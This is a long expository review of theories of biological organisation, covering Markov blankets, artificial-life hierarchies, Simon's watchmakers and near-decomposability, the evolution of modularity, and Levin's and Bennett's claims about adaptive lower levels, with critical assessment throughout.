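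The recipe also works on a longer row of fifteen beads, divided into five groups of three. In each group, the middle bead is the interior and the two end beads are its blanket. If each group is then treated as a single thing, the third group is the interior of a larger unit, the second and fourth are its blanket, and the first and fifth are outside. A row of beads on springs therefore has blankets within blankets, although it doesn't make or repair anything.

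Ramstead and colleagues also simulated groups of model neurons that organised themselves so that their joint activity carried recoverable information about a pattern of stimuli. They gave all the cells a shared model of their world, so the result concerns what a group can represent and leaves open how separate cells would come to form a group that keeps them alive.

### Objections and replies

Bruineberg and colleagues say that researchers have mistaken a feature of a model for a feature of the system being modelled. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary of an organism a "Friston blanket", and argue that the tool's success is not evidence that the boundary exists.

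Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. The tap of a doctor's hammer makes neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire. In a network of these events, the hammer belongs to the command's blanket because the two share an effect, just as the power surge belonged to the movement's blanket. If blankets were the boundaries of agents, the hammer would be part of the patient's surface. Treating the spinal neurons as the interior does not solve the problem, because somebody else could move the leg by kicking it, and that kick would then be part of the blanket.

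Bruineberg and colleagues add that blankets depend on the model. A finer model of the reflex would put the tendon and the stretched muscle between the hammer and the neurons, and the blanket would move. Scientists choose a model based on the available data and the question they are asking, so they cannot simply detect an organism's blanket.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that the Markov blanket is a single mathematical object used in two settings. Similarly, the number 1 is the same number among the whole numbers and the real numbers, although only the real numbers include others arbitrarily close to it. He also denies that the free energy principle makes metaphysical claims. In his view, all scientific models are literally false but some are useful, and blankets are a way of modelling boundaries. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy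 Principle* (2022) takes a middle position, in which a modeller can start with a convenient description and refine it step by step into claims about real mechanisms.

These replies defend the mathematics, but they leave a builder without a test or a mechanism for self-maintenance. If a blanket is a useful description, finding one cannot settle whether a system maintains itself, and turning the description into a mechanism would require showing what produces and repairs the boundary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which works within the free energy framework, likewise states that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning" of a system into two interacting parts. In an ordinary feedforward neural network, each layer is a blanket between the layers before it and the layers after it, but that does not make the layers self-maintaining.

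*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) raises a more technical objection. It identifies two different definitions of the blanket in the theory's main papers. Under the first, internal and external states never act on each other directly. Under the second, they are statistically independent in the long run, given the blanket. The paper proves that neither definition implies the other.

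A membrane can carry every influence between the inside and outside of a cell, yet the two need not be independent given the membrane's present state. Similarly, two people who heard the same radio broadcast yesterday share information today, even if they have never met and the radio was the only channel between them. The radio is now silent, so its present state does not account for what they have in common.

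Biehl and colleagues also give a counterexample to a central step in the original theory, from having a blanket to appearing to infer. They note that some later versions add an assumption that turns the system into a chain, in which sensory states no longer act directly on internal states, and they doubt that the word "sensory" still fits. They do not claim to have refuted the general idea.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, concede that some of the observations are correct and that early papers left a condition unstated. They say that the principle applies only where both definitions hold, and that the chain is a special case that may be common where influences act over short distances, as in a simple cell. They also acknowledge that they define a "thing" as whatever has a blanket and assume a steady state.

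How often both definitions hold in living things is therefore an empirical question. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard models, a pair of coupled chaotic systems and a network of interacting spins. The statistical blanket did not reliably appear, even when the internal and external parts had no direct connection. Organisms are far from equilibrium, so this result counts against the assumption that sparse connections are enough to produce a statistical blanket.

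The theory's most important assumption for self-maintenance is a steady state, in which the overall pattern persists. The theory describes what follows from that persistence. The 1974 cell instead began with particles that decay, and the model showed how some of them came to persist together for a while. A blanket may help a researcher find a candidate unit, but the researcher still has to show that the unit keeps itself going.

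### Attempts to grow a new level

Artificial life researchers have tried to produce larger units directly. In *Ansatz for Dynamical Hierarchies* (2001), Steen Rasmussen and colleagues simulated small particles on a two-dimensional grid. The first level consisted of water and single molecules, some of which attract water and some of which repel it. The molecules formed chains at the second level, and in water these chains clustered into micelles at the third, with their water-repelling ends tucked inside. Each new level had properties that the one below lacked. For example, a micelle has an inside, unlike a single molecule. From this they proposed a general rule (the "ansatz", or working assumption) that reaching each higher level requires more complex basic objects.

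Dominique Gross and Barry McMullin challenged the rule in the same issue of the journal, in *Is It the Right Ansatz?*. The Game of Life is an obvious difficulty for it, because its squares have only two states, yet people have built gliders, devices that fire gliders, and working computers from them. The simulation's three levels of structure are also weak evidence that self-maintaining units can nest. The micelles at the top level form because their molecules have water-repelling ends, and they do not make those molecules themselves.

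Hiouani, Djedi and colleagues (2024) explicitly aimed for nested autopoiesis in *A multi-level autopoietic system to develop an artificial embryogenesis process*. Their model, first presented at the European Conference on Artificial Life in 2017, grows an artificial organism from one stem cell. It has three levels (cells, tissues and an organ), and every individual at each level has two numbers between 0 and 1. The "individual report" is passed up the levels and measures how well construction is going, while the "autopoietic factor" is passed down and controls whether more components are made.

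At the start the organ does not exist, so its report is 0 and its factor is 1. Because the factor is above the organ's threshold, the program starts producing tissues. Each tissue compares its own factor with its own threshold and produces cells. Each cell chooses its next action using a small artificial gene network that keeps a record of earlier actions. The results of these actions change the cell's report, the cells' reports change the tissue's, and the tissues' reports change the organ's. This continues until the organ's factor falls to its threshold.

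Hiouani and colleagues report that the organism builds itself and that evolution and diversity also appeared. But the designers supplied the three levels. The organ has an entry in the program before any cell has divided, and the stem cell carries a table listing each tissue with its starting cell and its maximum length and width. The paper calls the concept of levels "a metaphor" for sets of parameters. The system also stops when construction is complete, so the organism does not keep producing itself. The model is therefore better evidence about how levels might signal to one another than about how a level could arise.

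Larger self-maintaining units can also evolve. In what biologists call a "transition in individuality", formerly independent reproducers begin to reproduce as one, as when single cells gave rise to animals. *Toward Open-Ended Fraternal Transitions in Individuality* (2019) describes DISHTINY, a platform that Matthew Moreno and Charles Ofria built to study such transitions. Its digital cells live on a grid, collect a resource and use it to reproduce. A cell's offspring can stay in its group or found a new one, and groups can belong to larger groups. Cells that coordinate their activity in space and time collect more of the resource.

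In many runs the cells evolved to direct resources to their small group, and in many others to the larger group. They shared resources, divided up reproduction, pooled stocks to give new groups a good start, and sometimes evolved to kill themselves after a harmful mutation. This is the strongest of these results because evolution determined how far the cells would give up their own reproduction for a group. However, Moreno and Ofria designed the platform to encourage transitions. They built in the two levels of group and the reward for coordination, and evolution tuned the settings of strategies they had written by hand.

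The experiments in *Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, began with much less built in. The main experiment starts with about 130,000 strings of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly picks two strings, joins them end to end, runs the result as a program that can rewrite itself, and separates them again. There is no goal or reward. Little happens for a long time, but in many runs a string eventually appears that copies itself over its partner and spreads through the population. This can happen even without random mutation, because the programs alter one another.

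So a unit that reproduces can arise from parts that do not. These programs are not self-maintaining in the way a cell is, because they have no boundary and a string stays unchanged in memory when nothing runs it. The main experiment kept every string at 64 bytes, which left little room for small replicators to combine into a larger one.

Lenia, a version of the Game of Life that Bert Chan introduced in 2019, replaces on-or-off squares with continuous values and supports hundreds of smooth moving patterns that look like microscopic animals. After adding several channels of matter and searching many possible rules, Chan reported patterns that copy themselves. He also reported patterns whose internal regions do different jobs, which he called "virtual eukaryotes". Flow Lenia (2023) conserves the total amount of matter and lets each patch of matter carry its own rules, so different kinds of pattern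 can compete in one world. Division of labour inside a pattern is progress towards complex individuals, but the specialised regions are not necessarily units that maintain themselves.

There are also claims of a second level of autopoiesis in the Game of Life itself. Hiouani and colleagues note that Peter Turney (2021) evolved starting patterns for the game and found that fitter patterns were associated with more numerous and more varied "multicellular" autopoietic structures. This claim depends largely on a loose definition of autopoiesis, as does the claim that a motionless block of live cells is autopoietic.

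### Counting the levels

Comparing these systems would be easier with a neutral way to count levels. Martinez-Saito (2025), in *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter*, presents an algorithm that groups moving particles into a tree of clusters within larger clusters. It runs during the simulation and doesn't need the number of levels to be set in advance. Each cluster gets a "lifeness" score, which is roughly the information needed to describe it multiplied by how long it lasts. In 41 simulated worlds, Martinez-Saito found preliminary evidence that lifeness depends on the range of the forces between particles, with the most lifelike clusters near the border between order and disorder.

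The method can find a hierarchy that nobody designed, but its branches are clusters that persist, and a cluster can persist without producing anything. Its count of levels is therefore probably too high, as a count of Markov blankets would be.

By a stricter count that includes only units that make or copy themselves, simulations have reached one level that their designers did not build in. Self-copying programs arose from random bytes in *Computational Life*. Closed cells formed from loose particles in McMullin and Varela's reconstruction of the 1974 model, although its designers chose the reactions. DISHTINY reached two further levels of group, but its designers had defined both in advance. None of these systems has, without a designer specifying the higher level, produced a second-order unit, meaning one made of self-maintaining units that arose in the same run.

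## Why systems made of stable parts are easier to build and to change

Levels of organization are hard to grow in a computer but common throughout nature. Molecules make up organelles, organelles make up cells, and cells make up organs. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) explained this by considering how long complex systems take to form. His argument holds even if the parts do not maintain themselves.

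### The two watchmakers

In Simon's parable, Hora and Tempus each make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and a half-built watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora fits ten parts into a subassembly that holds together, ten of these into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. When Hora stops to answer the phone, only the few pieces he was joining fall apart, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

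Simon supposed a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Although Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. A direct calculation gives about 2,000 times.

Let p be the chance of interruption at each placement, q = 1 − p, and n the number of pieces in an assembly. An attempt succeeds with probability qⁿ, so the maker needs 1/qⁿ attempts on average. Each attempt, finished or not, lasts (1 − qⁿ)/p placements on average. Multiplying the two gives

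placements per finished assembly = (1/qⁿ − 1) / p

Tempus succeeds in about 43 of every million attempts, so he needs about 23,000 attempts of 100 placements each, or 2.3 million placements. Hora needs about 1.1 attempts of 9.6 placements for each assembly, or about 1,170 placements for all 111 assemblies. Tempus therefore needs just under 2,000 times as many placements as Hora.

Simon multiplied three ratios instead:

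1/111 × 100/5 × 0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4,000

The first factor allows for Hora's 111 assemblies, the second compares the work each man loses per attempt (100 parts against five), and the third compares the number of attempts. Five is a fair figure for an attempt that the phone interrupts, but about nine in ten of Hora's attempts run to the end and use all ten placements. With the true average of 9.6 placements per attempt in place of 5, Simon's formula also gives about 2,000.

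The slip does little harm, since Simon told readers not to take the figure seriously. He thought his assumptions understated the advantage, because a large unfinished assembly is probably more likely to fall apart than a small one. The ratio also depends heavily on p:

| Chance of interruption per placement | Tempus, placements per watch | Hora, placements per watch | Tempus ÷ Hora |
|---|---|---|---|
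| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 29,900 | 1,141 | 26 |
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 |

Without interruptions, Tempus is faster, because Hora has to fit 110 subassemblies as well as the 1,000 parts. The two watchmakers take equally long at roughly one interruption per 5,000 placements.

Simon was mainly interested in evolution, where parts assemble without a watchmaker. Pieces that drift together separate again unless they happen to form a stable arrangement, which can then become a piece of something larger. Many of these arrangements can form at the same time, so the time needed depends on the number of levels. With ten pieces to a level, a thousand parts make three levels and a million parts make six, so a structure a thousand times larger takes only about twice as long. Simon concluded that, among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones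 that have the time to evolve".

He extended the idea to problem solving. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has 100¹⁰ combinations, and a burglar trying them blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about 500. Like the stability of Hora's subassemblies, the clicks show which partial results are worth keeping.

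### Near-decomposability

Simon's watchmaker parable explains why stable parts make a system easier to build. His second idea, near-decomposability, helps to explain why they also make it easier to understand and change. A system is nearly decomposable when interactions are strong within its subsystems and weak but not negligible between them.

His example is a well-insulated building. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has cubicles at 30 and 10 degrees and another, of the same size, has cubicles at 16 and 8. Within hours the first room settles close to 20 degrees and the second close to 12. Over several days both drift towards 16. The rooms change almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each affects the other only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict the slow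 drift.

The thick wall corresponds to the narrow interface in the definition of a module. Rearranging the cubicles in one room hardly affects the other room if the average temperature stays the same. Networks of on-off switches have an exact counterpart. *Modularity of biological systems* (2023) proves that when such a network's wiring splits into modules, its behaviour over time splits in a corresponding way, and that controlling the modules is enough to control the whole network.

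Simon thought that most systems in nature were close to this pattern, though such systems are a tiny minority of all possible systems. Stability explains why hierarchies can form quickly, but not why the parts of an evolved network stay separate when any mutation might connect them.

### Two ways to evolve modules

Researchers have studied that question mostly by evolving small simulated networks. A program starts with a population of random networks, scores them on a task, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. When the task stays the same, the networks that evolve usually have no distinct modules.

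Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported in 2005 that networks evolve modules if the task keeps changing but its subproblems stay the same. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates on goals such as "exactly one of x and y is on, AND exactly one of z and w is on", and every so often they replaced the AND with an OR. The circuits evolved a module for each half of the problem, and when the goal switched, evolution quickly rewired the connections between the modules. Circuits evolved on a fixed goal were not modular and adapted more slowly. Circuits that began with modules soon lost them when the goal stopped changing.

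A network with only two connections, of strengths a and b, shows why this might happen. Suppose the task requires a + b = 1. Then (0.5, 0.5), (0.3, 0.7) and (1, 0) all work, and nothing favours (1, 0), where the output depends on only one input. If the goal instead alternates between a + b = 1 and a − b = 1, only (1, 0) satisfies both, so a population evolving under the alternating goals ends up there. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) analysed a similar model mathematically in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* to explain both the modules and the faster evolution.

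It is unclear how many natural environments change in this way, so Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tried a simpler selection pressure. They kept the goal fixed and penalised connections, because connections in a brain take up material and energy. In the two-connection example, a penalty on each connection would also favour (1, 0) over (0.5, 0.5).

Clune and colleagues' main task used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to report, for each of the 256 possible images, whether both sides contained an object. The networks had at most 23 nodes. Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials with selection for performance alone and 50 that also selected, more weakly, for a low sum of squared connection lengths. Each trial had 1,000 networks and lasted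 25,000 generations.

To measure modularity they used a standard score, Q. A program divides the network into groups in whatever way gives the highest value of

Q = Σ [ l/L − (k/2L)² ]

where L is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside a given group, k is the number of connection ends attached to that group's nodes, and the sum runs over the groups. The second term is the share of connections one would expect inside the group by chance. Two triangles joined by a single connection score 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36.

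The networks with a connection cost reached a median Q of 0.42, against 0.18 for the others. The best division of the network put the left and right inputs into different modules in 56% of the trials with a cost and in none of the trials without one. The median network with a cost solved the task perfectly, while the median network without one got 98% of the images right. The cost therefore improved performance, probably because evolution had fewer connections to adjust.

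Clune and colleagues then changed the question from "both sides" to "either side" for perfect networks that had evolved with and without a connection cost. Those with the cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, and those without it needed 65. In the opposite direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5. Only the first group kept the cost after the switch, so these figures include both the benefit of starting with a modular network and any benefit of the continuing cost. The finding also held for logic problems built from several separate parts, and when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length.

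### What later work changed

In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, the same team (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reported that a connection cost produces modules and also arranges them in levels. Networks without the cost did not develop levels, even when the task was itself hierarchical. Hierarchy improved adaptability after the team controlled for modularity, which gives some support to Simon's view that levels matter in their own right.

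In simulations, modules can also evolve without a penalty on connections or a changing goal. Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, argued that multiplying by a random number is closer to biology, because mutations change binding energies roughly additively and binding strength depends exponentially on energy. Multiplication also keeps a weak connection weak. On the problem a + b = 1, populations with additive mutations spread out along the line of solutions, while those with multiplicative mutations gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1). On larger problems made of separate parts, populations with either kind of mutation found solutions, but multiplicative mutations produced modular networks and additive ones generally did not.

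*Emergence and maintenance of functional modules in signaling pathways* (Soyer, 2007) models the evolution of cell signalling, starting with one receptor that couples two signals to two responses. Under constant selection for keeping the responses separate, two distinct pathways evolved, but they lasted only while mutations that created new interactions were rare.

Changing goals are also not enough to produce modularity. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) found that modularity rose in gene networks when they had to produce a second, partly overlapping pattern of gene activity as well as the first. But when *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) tested networks whose whole target pattern kept alternating, as it might for a host fighting a parasite, no combination of settings increased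 modularity. Modularity also failed to rise in a variant where only half the genes mattered to that contest, so keeping part of the task constant was not enough by itself.

The evidence from real organisms is weaker than the evidence from simulations. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) ranked the habitats of 117 bacteria from very constant (inside a host's cells) to very variable (soil) and compared them with the modularity of each species' metabolism. The correlation was 0.63, or 0.24 after adjustment for network size. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (Takemoto, 2013) repeated the analysis for 115 bacteria and found a correlation of 0.31 with the old reaction data but −0.03 with an updated database. The original link was probably due to reactions missing from the old data. Takemoto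 did not rule out an effect of habitat, but it is currently hard to claim that these bacteria confirm the theory.

### Modules as by-products, and what they cost

A high modularity score does not show that the modules have a function. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* (Wang and Zhang, 2007) examined the network of yeast proteins that bind to one another. Without the interactions that other researchers had only inferred, the network scored about 0.65, compared with 0.58 for randomly rewired versions. But whether two proteins shared a module explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether they shared a function.

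Wang and Zhang then grew a network with no selection at all. At each step they copied a random node and its connections, then deleted connections until the two copies shared 90% of them. After 300 steps the modularity score was 0.67, so a network can score this high without selection. The left-right split in the retina networks is therefore better evidence than their Q of 0.42, because it ties the modules to the two halves of the task.

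Modules also have drawbacks, as Hora's extra 110 placements suggest. Clune and colleagues accepted the common view that the best possible non-modular design usually beats the best possible modular one. Their modular networks won because evolution could find them. An engineer with more time or a stronger search method might do better with a non-modular design, and gradient descent is much stronger than the random mutations in these experiments.

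A constant environment can favour less modular systems in nature too. *E. coli*, which moves between its host's gut and the outside world, has separate pathways for making histidine (an amino acid) and purines (ingredients of DNA). Its relative *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, so it always needs to make histidine. Parter and colleagues describe how *Buchnera* has merged parts of the two pathways and uses fewer enzymes.

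Modularity can be useful only up to a point. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) evolved reservoir networks, in which training adjusts only the final readout, to forecast chaotic systems. When selected only for prediction, the networks settled into a narrow middle range of modularity, and evolution then reduced their connection costs within that range. In the retina experiments, by contrast, networks with lower connection costs were more modular.

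### How far the argument reaches

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) uses Simon's parable of the watchmakers to discuss how to organise systems of several AI agents. The parable fits where work can fail halfway and finished pieces survive, as when an agent's tested code remains usable after the next step goes wrong. It fits less well where the whole unfinished state can be saved, which Tempus could not do with a half-built watch. Developers who train a neural network store copies of all its weights at intervals, so after a crash they lose only the work since the last copy, however much the network's parts depend on one another.

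The experiments on evolved networks add a separate reason for modules, which speed up adaptation when a goal changes but its sub-goals stay the same. Together these are good grounds for using bounded parts where parts fail or goals change, but they do not favour parts that maintain themselves. Simon's stable structures included crystals and nylon, as well as structures that, like living cells, are stable only while energy flows through them. How a part stays stable makes no difference to his calculation, so Hora's advantage over Tempus would be the same whether his subassemblies repaired themselves or he glued them together.

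## Whether intelligence depends on adaptation at the lower levels

In Simon's account, the parts of a system only have to hold together. A more demanding proposal is that each lower-level part should also adapt, sensing its own situation and changing its behaviour without instructions from above. This is called delegation. Delegation might merely help a system to be intelligent, or intelligence might be impossible without it. The second claim is much bolder, and the case for it rests mainly on experiments with animals and on a mathematical theorem.

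### Competent parts and the cognitive light cone

The biologist Michael Levin (2022) argues in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* that every intelligent agent is a collective whose parts solve problems of their own. In an animal, networks of molecules regulate each cell's chemistry, cells keep themselves alive and respond to their neighbours, and tissues restore their shape after an injury. Levin calls this multiscale competency.

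Levin explains the advantage of adaptive parts with the example of teaching a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Nobody knows how to do this by controlling its neurons one by one. Training works because the bird rearranges its own neurons, so the trainer doesn't need to know anything about them. He thinks bodies use their cells in much the same way. The larger system changes the conditions its parts face, and the parts adapt in ways that produce a result that suits the whole.

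Levin compares agents by the size of the goals they can pursue. A goal here is any state that a system works to reach and returns to when disturbed, so even a thermostat has a very small one. An agent's cognitive light cone is the region of space and time that its largest goals cover. A bacterium follows the local sugar concentration from moment to moment. A dog remembers more and plans further ahead, but cannot care about what will happen in the next town in two weeks. A human can work to stabilise food prices over the coming century. The cone's extent in space and its extent in time need not grow together. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of a honey bee, which navigates over long distances but plans only a short way ahead.

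On this account, cells enlarge their light cones by joining up. No single cell in a salamander's leg has the goal of a complete leg, but together the cells rebuild one after an amputation. Levin thinks cells join up largely through electrical signals.

Levin's light cone is a helpful picture, but it has no agreed unit of measurement. Levin also holds that experiments should determine how much agency a system has, by finding which kind of model works best for predicting and controlling the system. A light cone is therefore partly a feature of the observer's model, like the "allopoietic roles" that troubled Maturana and Varela.

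Pezzulo and Levin apply this biology to AI design. They define intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", which they attribute to the psychologist William James, and add the ability to take on new kinds of problem. They then draw five design principles from organisms, which are autonomous from the start, assemble themselves from active parts, keep rebuilding themselves, exploit physical constraints, and coordinate their parts through constant signalling. They also describe the levels with nested Markov blankets, while acknowledging the criticism of that idea. Unlike organisms, most current AI is in their view a single intelligent program imposed on inert hardware, although they see autonomy increasing as developers adopt methods such as self-play.

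The paper discloses that Levin's laboratory has a sponsored research agreement with Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work on AI inspired by biology but not modelled on the brain. That is close to the kind of AI the paper recommends. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the experiments behind the paper's argument, but not to dismiss the argument.

### What the animal experiments show

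In the best-known case, some tadpoles with eyes grafted onto their tails can learn from what those eyes detect, even though the eyes' nerves reach the spinal cord instead of the brain. In *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning* (2017), the experimenters used a drug that acts on serotonin receptors to encourage nerves to grow from the grafts. They then trained the tadpoles with punishments to distinguish colours. Between the first and last sessions, punishments fell by half for the tadpoles that learned and stayed constant for the others.

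The experiment shows that a nervous system can use an eye on the tail, where no tadpole has ever had one, without further evolution. However, *Albino Xenopus laevis tadpoles prefer dark environments compared to wild type* cites evidence that tadpoles can respond to light, and to changes in its wavelength, without eyes, perhaps through the pineal gland. A response to colour therefore doesn't prove that the tail eye is responsible, which makes the comparison with animals whose grafts have no working nerves important. The result also tells us less about whether the cells below the nervous system are solving problems, because it concerns the nervous system itself, which is already widely accepted to be capable of learning.

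Newts provide an example that doesn't involve the brain. The fine tubes in their kidneys normally have eight to ten cells around their circumference. When experimenters produce newts with extra copies of their genes, the cells are larger, and fewer of them form a tube of the same size. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the tube.

This shows that newt tissue can reach the same shape by different physical means, but it doesn't show how. If something fixes the tube's circumference at 80 units, eight cells 10 units wide will fit around it, or four cells 20 units wide, without any cell detecting how many neighbours it has. The single bent cell is harder to explain this way because it uses a different mechanism. The experiment leaves open the important question of what fixes the tube's size.

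The flatworm case is the most surprising and has the newest data. Barium blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells, and it makes a flatworm's head disintegrate. The worm then grows a new head that works in barium. Levin argues that flatworms never meet barium in nature, so they are unlikely to have evolved a response to it, and that their cells are replaced too slowly for resistant ones to take over. He concludes that the cells find, among tens of thousands of genes, the few they need to adjust.

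Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, measured gene activity in individual worms because the laboratory's earlier study had pooled them. They kept 50 worms in separate dishes of barium solution. Most lost their heads and regrew them, and some died. After 23 days, the researchers compared 12 worms that had new heads with six intact worms from plain water. Of 39,721 genes, 69 were more active in the barium worms and 63 were less active, about 0.3% in total. Worms that had recently regrown from pieces of tail in plain water differed from the intact worms in 1,853 genes.

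The small number of changed genes would be expected if the cells had found an efficient solution, but also if barium had triggered a ready-made response to any disturbance of electrical balance. Levin himself suggests that the cells may be treating barium like a more familiar disturbance. The researchers had expected the barium worms to find different solutions from one another, but gene activity did not vary significantly more among them than among the intact worms. They identified one common strategy, with a possible variant, which fits a ready-made response at least as well as a separate search by each worm. They sampled only worms that had fully regenerated, so the data cannot show how the failures differed. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) describes the worms' ability as one "that we do not yet understand", which seems fair.

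Pezzulo and Levin's clearest evidence that a whole can direct its parts is that a salamander's tail, grafted to the animal's side, slowly turns into a limb. Undamaged cells at the tail's tip become fingers. Something beyond the cells' immediate surroundings must be influencing them, and Levin believes it is a pattern stored by the body as a whole.

These cases make a good argument that the lower levels of animals adapt, and that animals recover from strange injuries because of it. They cannot show that intelligence depends on it, because none of them compares two otherwise similar systems, one with adaptable parts and one without. (Simulations in which competent cells help a population evolve faster come closer to such a comparison.)

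### Bennett's stacks

Bennett (2024, revised February 2026) tries to give a general reason in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* He answers yes, but by "more intelligent" he means adapting with fewer examples and less energy. He notes that mainstream AI research usually uses the word to mean performance across tasks, and that his claim concerns today's typical AI systems rather than all possible ones.

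He describes any system as a stack of layers, where the behaviour of each layer consists of behaviour in the layer below. A Python program runs on an interpreter written in C, which runs on machine code, which runs on a chip. Likewise, cells make up organs, which make up an animal. In a typical AI system only the top of the stack adapts, while the chip and its instruction set (the list of basic operations it can perform) do not change. In an animal, adaptation extends down to the cells. Splitting the training of one network across a thousand processors does not count as delegation, because none of the processors has any control over what it does.

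The theorem needs some definitions:

- A *program* is a condition that is true in some states of the world and false in others. (It isn't a piece of software.)
- A *vocabulary* is the finite set of programs that a layer can express.
- A *statement* is any set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together. The empty set counts, and commits the system to nothing.
- The *extension* of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, including itself. These are the ways of adding further commitments to it.
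- The *weakness* of a statement is the number of statements in its extension.
- A *policy* is a statement that governs what the system does. It is correct for a task if, in the situations the task covers, it allows all the correct outputs and no others.

A machine with two switches might have a vocabulary of two programs, A ("the first switch is on") and B ("the second switch is on"). These give four possible statements: the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. A statement's weakness is the number of these four that contain it, counting itself, so a weaker policy leaves more options open. The empty statement has a weakness of 4, {A} has 2 and {A, B} has 1.

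Weakness is different from simplicity. Bennett's example is "all things are blue crabs", which is short but rules out nearly everything.

### The Law of the Stack

Each layer supplies the vocabulary for the one above. The upper layer gets one program for each statement in the extension of the lower layer's policy, and that program is true exactly when the statement is true. A more restrictive lower policy therefore leaves the upper layer with fewer programs.

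Bennett measures the adaptability of the upper layer by its *utility*, which is the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. The Law of the Stack is then

U + N ≤ 2^W

where U is the utility of the upper layer's task, N is the number of correct outputs for that task, and W is the weakness of the policy below.

The proof takes three steps:

1. By the definition of utility, U + N is the weakness of the weakest correct policy in the upper layer. That is a count of statements, so it cannot exceed the number of statements the upper layer can make.
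2. Every statement is a subset of the upper vocabulary. A vocabulary of V programs has 2^V subsets, so there are at most 2^V statements.
3. The upper vocabulary has at most one program for each statement in the lower policy's extension, so V is at most W. Hence U + N is at most 2^W.

To illustrate with the two switches, suppose the lower layer only has to handle situations where the first switch is on, and that every output is then correct. Both the empty policy and {A} are correct for this task. The upper layer's task is similar, but covers situations where both switches are on.

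When the lower layer has the empty policy, the upper vocabulary has four programs: "always true", "first on", "second on" and "both on". All four are true when both switches are on, so each of their 16 subsets is a valid statement. The correct outputs are the eight that include "both on". The weakest correct policy is the empty one, with a weakness of 16, so the utility is 16 − 8 = 8. If the lower layer adopts {A} instead, only "first on" and "both on" remain in the upper vocabulary.

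| Policy below | Its weakness, W | Statements available above | Correct outputs, N | Utility, U | U + N | Ceiling, 2^W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| {A} | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The two policies do equally well at the lower task. But the lower layer with {A} is more constrained than the task requires, which reduces the options for the layer above from 16 to 4. Bennett therefore advises imposing no constraint on the lower layers that the system can do without. He also describes a cancer-like failure, in which the constraints become so tight that no policy suits every part.

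### Slack is not learning

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish that the lower layers have to adapt. W is the number of options that the lower policy leaves open at one moment, and none of the three steps requires that policy to change. The empty policy in the example has a weakness of 4 whether the switches learn or are hard-wired.

A fixed layer can therefore satisfy the law easily if it is permissive, and computer hardware is very permissive. If a single 64-bit register, a small storage slot inside a processor, has one program for each bit being on, the empty policy has a weakness of 2^64, or about 18 quintillion. The ceiling on the layer above is then 2^(2^64), a number with more than five quintillion digits. No software comes near this ceiling, so rewiring the register to raise it would achieve nothing.

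The ceiling is also often well above what the upper layer could reach even in principle. If the two-switch vocabulary can express "off" as well as "on", it has nine statements, because each switch can be on, off or unmentioned. The ceiling is then 2^9 = 512. But many of the resulting programs contradict one another, so the upper layer can make only 50 statements.

A high ceiling is in any case only a necessary condition. It doesn't make the upper layer good at anything.

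Bennett also compares a layer to a window on the world. A layer that can change its policy can move the window to wherever the view is most useful, while a fixed instruction set cannot. This argument concerns which vocabulary the upper layer gets, whereas the theorem limits only the vocabulary's size. It's plausible, and Bennett gives practical examples. Code in C can be far more efficient than the same code in Python, and engineers sometimes use chips that they can rewire for a particular job. Still, an ordinary processor can compute whatever the rewired chip computes, given enough time and memory, so the benefit is greater speed and lower energy use. These count as intelligence on Bennett's definition but not on most others.

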